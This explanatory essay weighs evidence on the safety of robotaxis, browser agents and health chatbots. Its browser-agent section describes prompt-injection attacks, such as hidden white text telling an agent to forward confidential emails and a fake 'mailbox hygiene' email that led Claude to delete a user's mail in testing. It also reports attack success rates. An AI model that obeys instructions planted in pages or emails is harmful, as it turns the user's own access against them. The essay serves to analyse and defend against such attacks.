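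Insurance claims support the result. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files driverless crash reports, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's studies. Because this method doesn't use mileage, it cannot show how often the cars crash, but it also isn't affected by mileage errors.

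### Objections to the baseline

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people looking at their phones, often in old cars. A passenger's real alternative may be a sober taxi driver in a new one. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody publishes comparable figures for taxis or sober drivers. The insurance study partly addresses the objection about old cars, since Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than newer human-driven vehicles. Comparisons with sober, attentive drivers have been made mainly in simulation.

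Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure. Waymo responds that crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. That seems a convincing answer, at least to the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement.

Some differences remain uncorrected. The mileage data do not show the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. None of the cities has much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behaviour contributed to them, because police data do not count untouched human-driven vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer but may miss crashes that robotaxis cause in ways particular to them, for example by stopping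 where other drivers don't expect it.

In June 2025 Waymo changed its data page to focus on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Critics could see this as a way to choose favourable measures. Waymo argues that human drivers rarely report small scrapes, and it still offers the figures for minor crashes as a download.

The figures also combine miles driven on different software releases over the years. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each to make a reliable comparison. So a record of 271.3 million miles is good evidence about the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about a recent update.

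### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

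Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, attributes the fault to software designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as being in the bus's way and move it on. The fault appeared in a release of 20 August 2025. Waymo updated the affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

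Two of Waymo's criteria can conflict at a school bus. The review of impeded progress penalises a car for holding up traffic, while the review of road rules requires it to wait. The recall filing does not mention the release review, so the conflict may not have contributed to the mistake. But software could do well on both criteria on average and still make the wrong choice at a school bus.

The violations continued after the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the update. The district asked Waymo not to operate on school mornings and afternoons. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo reported finishing it. Waymo said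 it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from the violations, so they did not raise its crash rates. Its chief safety officer said the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week, and the rate of violations may have been low. But a low rate is not very reassuring if the same software repeats the same mistake in every car, in front of children who expect traffic to stop.

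On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimates from a model that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. This comparison is relevant to how well the car reacted once the child appeared, but it leaves open whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave in school zones.

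Other rare situations led to more recalls in 2026. In April an empty Waymo slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road but did not stop. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand and something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer.

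Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. It stopped all US freeway service after California's ban and was still working on a repair when it announced the recall. The published comparison excludes freeways, so its 82% reduction in injury crashes could not have shown whether the cars were ready to drive on them.

### Cruise's collision and its reports to regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, also claimed to crash less often than human drivers. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, lost track of the woman underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

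Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but it was dangerous here because the car did not detect that the woman was under it. A tester might never have simulated a car pulling over with an undetected person underneath. A human driver might also have been unable to avoid the first collision, but most would have checked under the car before moving it.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. They played a video of the crash but did not point out that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant the video to show this, and that poor internet connections had probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive them. Cruise's first written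 report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

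Regulators who do little testing before release depend on what companies tell them afterwards. Omitting one manoeuvre from the company's account of a collision would hardly change the crash rate, since the collision is still counted. But the omission concealed the fault that regulators most needed to know about before deciding whether the other cars could stay on the road.

### Tesla's human monitors

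Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it did not have a permit for driverless service, it put employees in the driver's seat. In January 2026 it began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

A human monitor can prevent a crash the software would have caused, so Tesla could begin carrying passengers with a less proven system. But a person who has to intervene only once in several thousand miles gets bored. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

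Monitors also make the safety record harder to interpret. If Tesla's cars drove 100,000 miles without a crash and the monitors had intervened 20 times, the record would reflect the combined performance of the software and the monitors. To learn how the software would do alone, Tesla would have to reconstruct each intervention and estimate whether the car would have crashed without it. Waymo avoids this problem by counting only miles without a human driver.

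In 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the written descriptions in its crash reports confidential, so the public could see that a crash had happened but often not what the car or the monitor had done.

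## AI agents that act in a web browser

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for its user. It can schedule meetings, file expense claims or draft replies to emails by opening pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms, often in accounts the user has already logged in to. Some people write web pages and emails intended to take control of an agent that reads them. The developer therefore has to decide how often such attacks can succeed before the agent is too dangerous to release.

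### How prompt injection works

A browser agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and the text or a picture of the current page in a single input, chooses an action such as clicking a link, and then receives the resulting page. Most software keeps commands separate from data, so a spreadsheet will not delete a file because somebody typed "delete this file" into a cell. A language model has no equally firm boundary. It has learned to follow instructions in everyday language, and it has to judge from context which ones come from its user.

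In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text for the model to read and take as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to answer meeting requests. One email looks like a supplier's enquiry but also contains white text, invisible to the user, with an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent leaks the emails while the user waits for the replies.

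Browsing makes prompt injection more dangerous because any page, advertisement or embedded document may carry an attack, and because a hijacked agent can do so much. The developer cannot solve the problem by training the model to ignore all instructions on a page, since many tasks require it to follow some of them, such as the directions for filling in a form. An agent can also exceed its authorised scope with no attacker involved, but prompt injection lets an attacker use the user's own access to harm them.

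### The pilot of Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in Google's browser, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that the company had first run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked staff to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

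Anthropic's new safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. If each case is an independent trial, the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from about 7% to 18%. On a separate set of four kinds of browser-specific attack, including ones that use form fields people cannot see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not give the number of trials in that set, so readers cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound on the true success rate.

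Anthropic blocked Claude from some high-risk categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could choose which other sites it could visit. Claude had to ask them before publishing or buying anything or sharing personal data. Anthropic also rewrote the model's standing instructions and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious text.

An experimental "autonomous mode" let Claude act with fewer confirmations but kept some protection for the most sensitive actions. Anthropic ran all of its safety tests in this mode, so the 11.2% is an estimate for an agent whose user mostly doesn't check its work. A careful user might have stopped some of those attacks, but Anthropic did not measure how many.

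The company looked for volunteers whose computers were not used for anything safety-critical, and advised them to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical sites. It wanted to bring the success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but did not say what rate would be close enough. Outsiders therefore had no acceptance criterion for judging its later decisions.

### How the test results changed

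Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025. By then it had a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a new test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4, an older model, the rates were 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0%, so the improved safeguards made more difference than the change of model. Anthropic wrote that even a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". In December it made the extension available on its other paid plans.

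The reported success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, depends heavily on how successes are counted. Anthropic tells users that its safeguards keep the rate below 0.08% in an internal test that combines known attack techniques. A VentureBeat headline gave a rate of 31% before safeguards. The safeguards may explain much of this difference, but the two figures may also use different units. If an attacker gets many attempts in each environment, the share of environments with at least one success can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed.

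Opus 5 followed in July, and no attack on it as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

In 2026 Anthropic made its Claude in Chrome extension generally available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the evaluation developed for the pilot succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic retired that evaluation because it no longer showed differences between the models, and moved to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

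| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, with safeguards of November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

The two results for Opus 4.5 are the most informative in the table. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, the model had seemed to stop all but 1.4% of attacks. On the later test, 16.7% got through, about twelve times the earlier rate. Anthropic had changed its grading and now let the model reason before acting, which may account for part of the difference. But the safeguards, which had blocked most of the older attacks, blocked hardly any of the newer ones. They had probably learned to recognise the kinds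 of attack Anthropic already knew about.

The current safeguards may have the same weakness. They include detectors that scan each page for attacks and a classifier that checks each action before Claude takes it. With both in place, no attack in the new test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low-severity. These rates are much lower than the pilot's. But developers train safeguards on the attacks they have found, so the next collection of attacks could again produce a much higher rate.

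Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also warned that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In tests without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Such requests come from the user, unlike prompt injections, but the results show that a newer model is not necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and each new model needs to be tested again.

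### Why a low rate may be too high

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who would lose 99 times in 100 on a single attempt is therefore more likely than not to win eventually. The same calculation gives these results for some of Anthropic's measured rates:

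| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks may work on a model every time and others never. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. Independent attempts would have reached about 38% and 99%. The match between the last measured figure and the 63% calculated above is a coincidence. The formula exaggerated the effect of repeated attempts in this test, but making 100 attempts still raised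 the attacker's chance of success more than thirteenfold.

Repeated attempts also raised attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 when it controlled a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models resist attacks better. In a Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Attackers who adapt succeed more often than fixed tests suggest, because they can drop methods that fail and refine those that almost work.

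An attacker can also send the same email to a million people at little cost, as ordinary phishing shows, instead of repeatedly attacking one person. If a million users each met one attack a year and 0.08% of attacks succeeded, about 800 users would lose control of their agents. If each met one a week, more than 40,000 attacks a year would succeed. And because many users run the same model with the same safeguards, an attack that reliably works on one user's agent may work on most of the others, much as Waymo's cars shared the school-bus fault.

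The number of people harmed depends on how often users encounter attacks as well as how often those attacks succeed. Most pages contain no attack, so Anthropic's attack success rates alone are not enough to estimate that number. Anthropic's announcements do not report how many attacks users encountered during the pilot or how many succeeded, although these figures would have been some of the most useful evidence from a trial in real conditions.

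### OpenAI's choices for ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI gave browser agents to more people than Anthropic did, and sooner. In July 2025, a month before Anthropic's pilot, it began offering paying subscribers ChatGPT agent, which browses on a computer in OpenAI's data centres. In October it released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, and gave paying users a preview of an agent that could act inside the browser.

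OpenAI and Anthropic both had their agents ask users to confirm some actions, but their other limits differed. At launch, ChatGPT agent asked before consequential actions such as purchases, required the user to watch some sensitive work such as sending email, and refused certain tasks, including bank transfers. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser could not download files, install extensions or run code in the browser. It paused on some sensitive sites, such as those of banks, unless the user was watching, whereas Anthropic's pilot blocked financial sites altogether. OpenAI also let users run the agent logged out of their accounts, so that an attacker who misled it could not use it to read their email.

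The Decoder reports that in December 2025 OpenAI admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI compared it with scams and social engineering, which people have fought for decades without eliminating. It still offered the product, arguing that several layers of defence could make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, and that its own automated attacker could find weaknesses before criminals used them.

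The comparison with scams is a good argument against requiring that no attack ever succeed. Banks offer online accounts even though thieves sometimes empty them. But banks can often trace, freeze or refund a payment, and they know roughly what fraud costs them. Nobody can take back a confidential email once an agent has sent it to a stranger. The comparison also does not specify the rate of successful attacks at which OpenAI would consider an agent too easy to attack.

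Outsiders have little evidence for comparing the two companies' browser agents. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reported injection tests in four settings, including browsers, and showed for some of them how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from one test of known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Publishing more results also gives critics more bad numbers to quote, so a competitor's lack of published results is not a sign of safety.

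### Whether confirmations work

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop a prompt injection that has already fooled the model, because the user knows what they asked for. Someone who wanted the agent to reply to meeting requests will probably refuse when it asks to forward forty emails to an unknown address. This protection does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording, so it can still work against new kinds of injection.

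Asking for the user's approval works as a safeguard only if the user reads the request. An agent that asks twenty times a day, always about something harmless, trains its user to click "allow". Tesla's safety monitors have a similar difficulty staying attentive when little goes wrong. Research on older browser warnings suggests that both habit and design matter. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in 2013. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malicious software and phishing. Those warnings were about websites, so the percentages may not apply to requests from agents.

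Suppose 1% of attacks get past the model and the user catches 90% of those. Then 0.1% of attacks succeed, and 100 independent attempts have about a 10% chance of working at least once. If the user starts approving requests out of habit and catches only 50%, that chance rises to about 39%. A developer that relies on confirmations therefore needs to measure how often real users refuse a harmful request after weeks of approving harmless ones. Anthropic's published tests of the pilot do not include this measurement.

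The wording of the confirmation request also matters. "Send this email?" helps little if the user can't see the recipient or the attachment. Some harmful actions also look like part of the task, so a person who asked an agent to tidy an inbox may well approve a deletion that an attacker suggested.

Anthropic has since moved away from asking users to approve every action. Under the "Automatically approve" setting, Claude carries out actions it assesses as lower-risk and stops or blocks those that look unsafe. Anthropic describes this setting as the default in the side panel of its Cowork product. In Claude in Chrome, a classifier compares each proposed action with the user's original request, and users can turn off automatic approval if they prefer to approve actions themselves.

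Automatic approval by a classifier may well be safer than approval by a bored human. The classifier does not get tired, and users may pay more attention to the few questions that remain. But a classifier can only compare an action with the user's request, so it offers less protection when the request is vague. "Reply to Maria about Tuesday" rules out nearly everything an attacker would want, but "deal with my email" rules out very little. Automatic approval also removes a human check from outside the software. If an attack gets past both the agent and the classifier, the user may learn of it only from the consequences.

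### Release with limits, or wait

Critics thought the pilot's results were a reason to withhold the product. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without completely reliable protection. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quoted the next day, said that nobody knew how to defend against these attacks and that no AI agent was secure against them.

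Anthropic's announcements do not compare Claude with people facing the same prompt injection attacks. Anthropic has likened these attacks to phishing, and a common reply to concern about them is that people fall for tricks too. However, people would do much better than an agent against some of them. For example, people cannot see white text on a white page, so they would not follow instructions hidden there, and such attacks are therefore part of the agent's marginal risk.

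Anthropic's better argument for the pilot was that it could not learn enough in the laboratory. Its staff could not reproduce the full range of requests, websites and attacks that occur in real use, and other companies were already releasing agents. Later results give this argument some support. Anthropic now trains Claude on a library of attacks drawn from monitoring real use, automated attackers and outside red-teamers. It has not shown how much the pilot contributed, and it could have gathered some of the same evidence by paying testers to browse the real web with dummy accounts.

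Given the evidence available in August 2025, a trial with 1,000 informed volunteers, blocked sites and required confirmations seems defensible, but a general release would not have been. The volunteers accepted a risk to themselves, though they could not accept it for the colleagues and friends whose messages were in their inboxes. The expansion to every paid plan that December is harder to defend in hindsight, because a later test showed that the safeguards in place at the time stopped very few of the stronger attacks. Anthropic did not have those results when it decided to expand, but it did know that its earlier test used attack techniques that were already familiar.

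A developer can limit what a successful attack on a browser agent can do. If OpenAI is right that the problem has no full solution, meeting critics' demands for complete protection would keep these agents off the market indefinitely. However persuasive an attacker's text is, an agent without access to the user's bank account cannot empty it, and one that reads unfamiliar pages while logged out has no private messages to leak. Businesses can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains, which keeps it away from most pages a stranger could write, although strangers can still send it text through an approved email service. These restrictions make the agent less useful, since much of its appeal is that it can work wherever the user can. But they make a failure less severe even when the developer has underestimated its probability, as Anthropic apparently did in November 2025.

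## Health advice from chatbots

A chatbot that answers a health question only writes text, unlike a browser agent, which can delete a user's email by itself. The user decides whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or do nothing. The outcome therefore depends on whether the user understands and follows the advice, as well as on how good the advice is. To judge whether the advice is safe, a developer has to study the chatbot and its users together, which is harder than testing the chatbot alone.

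### Which health software the FDA regulates

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that such a product is safe and effective before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Congress also excluded decision support for health professionals, as long as the professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The exclusion for decision support does not cover software that advises patients.

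On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision support tools. It indicated that it will not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria, according to the National Law Review. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated a decision support tool as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool when only one option is clinically appropriate.

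Lawyers disagree about how much the revisions changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered them more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* found more flexibility in some areas but no wholesale revision. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. The agency could therefore change its approach again without new legislation.

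The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation. But neither document specifically mentions AI, so neither explicitly exempts chatbots. A general chatbot can answer health questions without approval mainly because its developer does not sell it as a diagnostic tool. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that references to disease or time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. A company that advertised a chatbot for deciding whether a feverish child needs an ambulance would probably face that oversight. If the company sells the same model as a general assistant, parents can still ask it that question.

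According to Gizmodo, Makary has said that some devices and software can provide health information without FDA regulation. People can still sue after an injury, and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over conversations that they say encouraged suicidal thoughts. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful, but it does not set a limit on how many emergencies a chatbot may miss.

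### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's main test of health advice is HealthBench, released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce the test's 5,000 conversations, which span 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, according to The Decoder. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model must write the reply. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from attempts to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

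Doctors wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if meeting it would mislead the user. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available, so it normally falls between 0 and 1.

Suppose a HealthBench checklist gives 10 points for telling a user who describes chest pain to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why and 5 for using plain language. A reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance earns 10 of the 20 points, a score of 0.5. A clear explanation of heart attacks that never mentions an ambulance gets the same score, although only the first reply is likely to save the user's life. An average score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60% of answers are safe, and it does not show how often a model leaves out the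 advice the user most needs.

Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care told Fierce Healthcare that the doctors' checklists were "a very good way to do such evaluations". They test something closer to real advice than a multiple-choice medical exam does. OpenAI also reported how consistent the answers were, which matters because a user who asks once might get the model's worst answer. TechRound notes that when a model answered the same question 16 times, its worst answer could score a third below its average.

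In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 on HealthBench, while GPT-4o, which far more people were using, scored 0.32. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers the kind of work clinicians bring to a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these results from September 2026:

| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
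| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI wrote the test, ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade them. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 33.1% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations from the original test, according to the listing site LLM Reference.

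When HealthBench Professional launched, answers written by doctors scored 43.7 and those from a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0. The Decoder reported that the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. The scores are good evidence that the software writes fuller answers by the standards of the benchmark's checklist, but weaker evidence that it is a better doctor. Doctors rarely treat people by writing one long message, and in person they can examine a patient and notice that she is struggling to breathe.

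### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice and the launch of ChatGPT Health

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to forbid the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT continued to answer medical questions. The law firm Baker Donelson read the change as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described it as shifting responsibility to users.

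The version effective from 20 November 2026 is clearer about whom the rule covers. OpenAI now forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people advice that requires a licence without involving a professional, and forbids customers from implying that the AI holds professional credentials. A start-up that sells a skin-diagnosis app built on OpenAI's model therefore needs a professional if the app's advice requires a licence, but the rule does not cover a person who asks ChatGPT about their own rash.

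On 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA revised its guidance, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as supporting medical care without replacing it, and as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Suggested uses include understanding a blood test and preparing questions for a doctor.

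OpenAI began with a waiting list and a small group of early users, and planned to open the product to everyone on the web and iOS within weeks. It did not offer the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and users could connect medical records only in the US. OpenAI kept health conversations separate from other chats and did not use them to train its foundation models.

These limits protect privacy better than they protect users from bad advice. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and anyone on the waiting list could keep doing so in the ordinary version. The staged release let OpenAI test the new features on a few people first, but it did not limit how many people relied on a chatbot when they were ill.

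In its announcement, OpenAI says it evaluates the model with HealthBench but gives neither a score nor a minimum that the model had to reach. It also says that more than 260 doctors commented on model answers over 600,000 times and helped shape how urgently the product tells people to seek care. OpenAI evidently expected some users to ask about urgent symptoms, even though it did not intend the product for diagnosis. A developer that defines a product's use more narrowly than its customers do can judge the product safe without assessing how they use it.

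### The Oxford trial

The best-known evidence on what people do with a chatbot's advice comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford. The trial had 1,298 online participants, chosen to match the UK's adult population (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). Each participant received a medical scenario, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly out of breath and exhausted. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, for example see a GP or go to hospital.

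Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that doctors helped write the ten scenarios. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search or their own judgement.

In a study covered by Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, researchers gave medical scenarios directly to AI models, which identified relevant conditions 95% of the time and recommended the right action more than 56% of the time. People who talked to the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in about 44%. A control group did at least as well as the people who used the models.

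The figures for choosing the right level of care are more relevant to safety than the fall from 95% to 35% in naming the condition. A person with a brain haemorrhage needs to get to hospital, whether or not they know what it is called. Even with the complete scenario, the models chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time. Better communication with users could have recovered about 12 percentage points, but the rest of the errors would have remained.

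Bean and colleagues found three reasons why the conversations went wrong. Participants often did not know what information the model needed. Small differences in how they asked led to very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants could not easily tell them apart. A test in which the model receives a complete description removes the first problem, and it cannot detect the third because nobody has to choose among the model's suggestions.

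The trial has weaknesses. The participants were acting out a scenario, so they could not notice a new symptom or feel the pain getting worse, and ten scenarios cover only a small part of medicine. The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and o3 scored about twice as high on HealthBench a year later. A current model might be more likely to ask the young man whether his neck is stiff. OpenAI claimed in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at asking for relevant context and recognising when a user may need urgent care. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI had not released its evaluation results for outside review.

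The trial's percentages probably don't describe today's chatbots, but its method is still sound. It tested the same models with and without human users, and showed that a good score for a model alone does not guarantee a good result when people use it.

### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care. For the study, published in February 2026, they wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties. Three doctors independently assigned each scenario a level of urgency, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team then presented each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 conversations. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the versions varied details such as the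 patient's race or gender, whether the patient lacked insurance, and whether a friend played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies it was tested on. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well on the two levels of urgency in between, and on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

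ChatGPT Health often made both kinds of error. It seems to have treated serious cases as less urgent than they were and minor cases as more urgent. Making it more cautious would therefore not be enough, because it would have to get better at telling them apart.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the chatbot told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

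The researchers also tested the banner that directs people to the 988 suicide and crisis line. It appeared more reliably in lower-risk conversations than in those where the user described a specific plan for self-harm. Judging the banner by its average success rate may therefore overestimate its value, because it fails more often for the people who need it most.

The researchers chose the scenarios partly to find difficult cases, so the 52% does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all real emergencies. The 960 conversations are also not independent trials, because they are variations on only 60 medical situations, and only a fraction of those are emergencies. Even a much lower rate would matter at OpenAI's scale. If one in 10,000 of its 230 million weekly health users had an emergency, and ChatGPT understated 5% of those emergencies, it would give false reassurance to 1,150 people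 a week.

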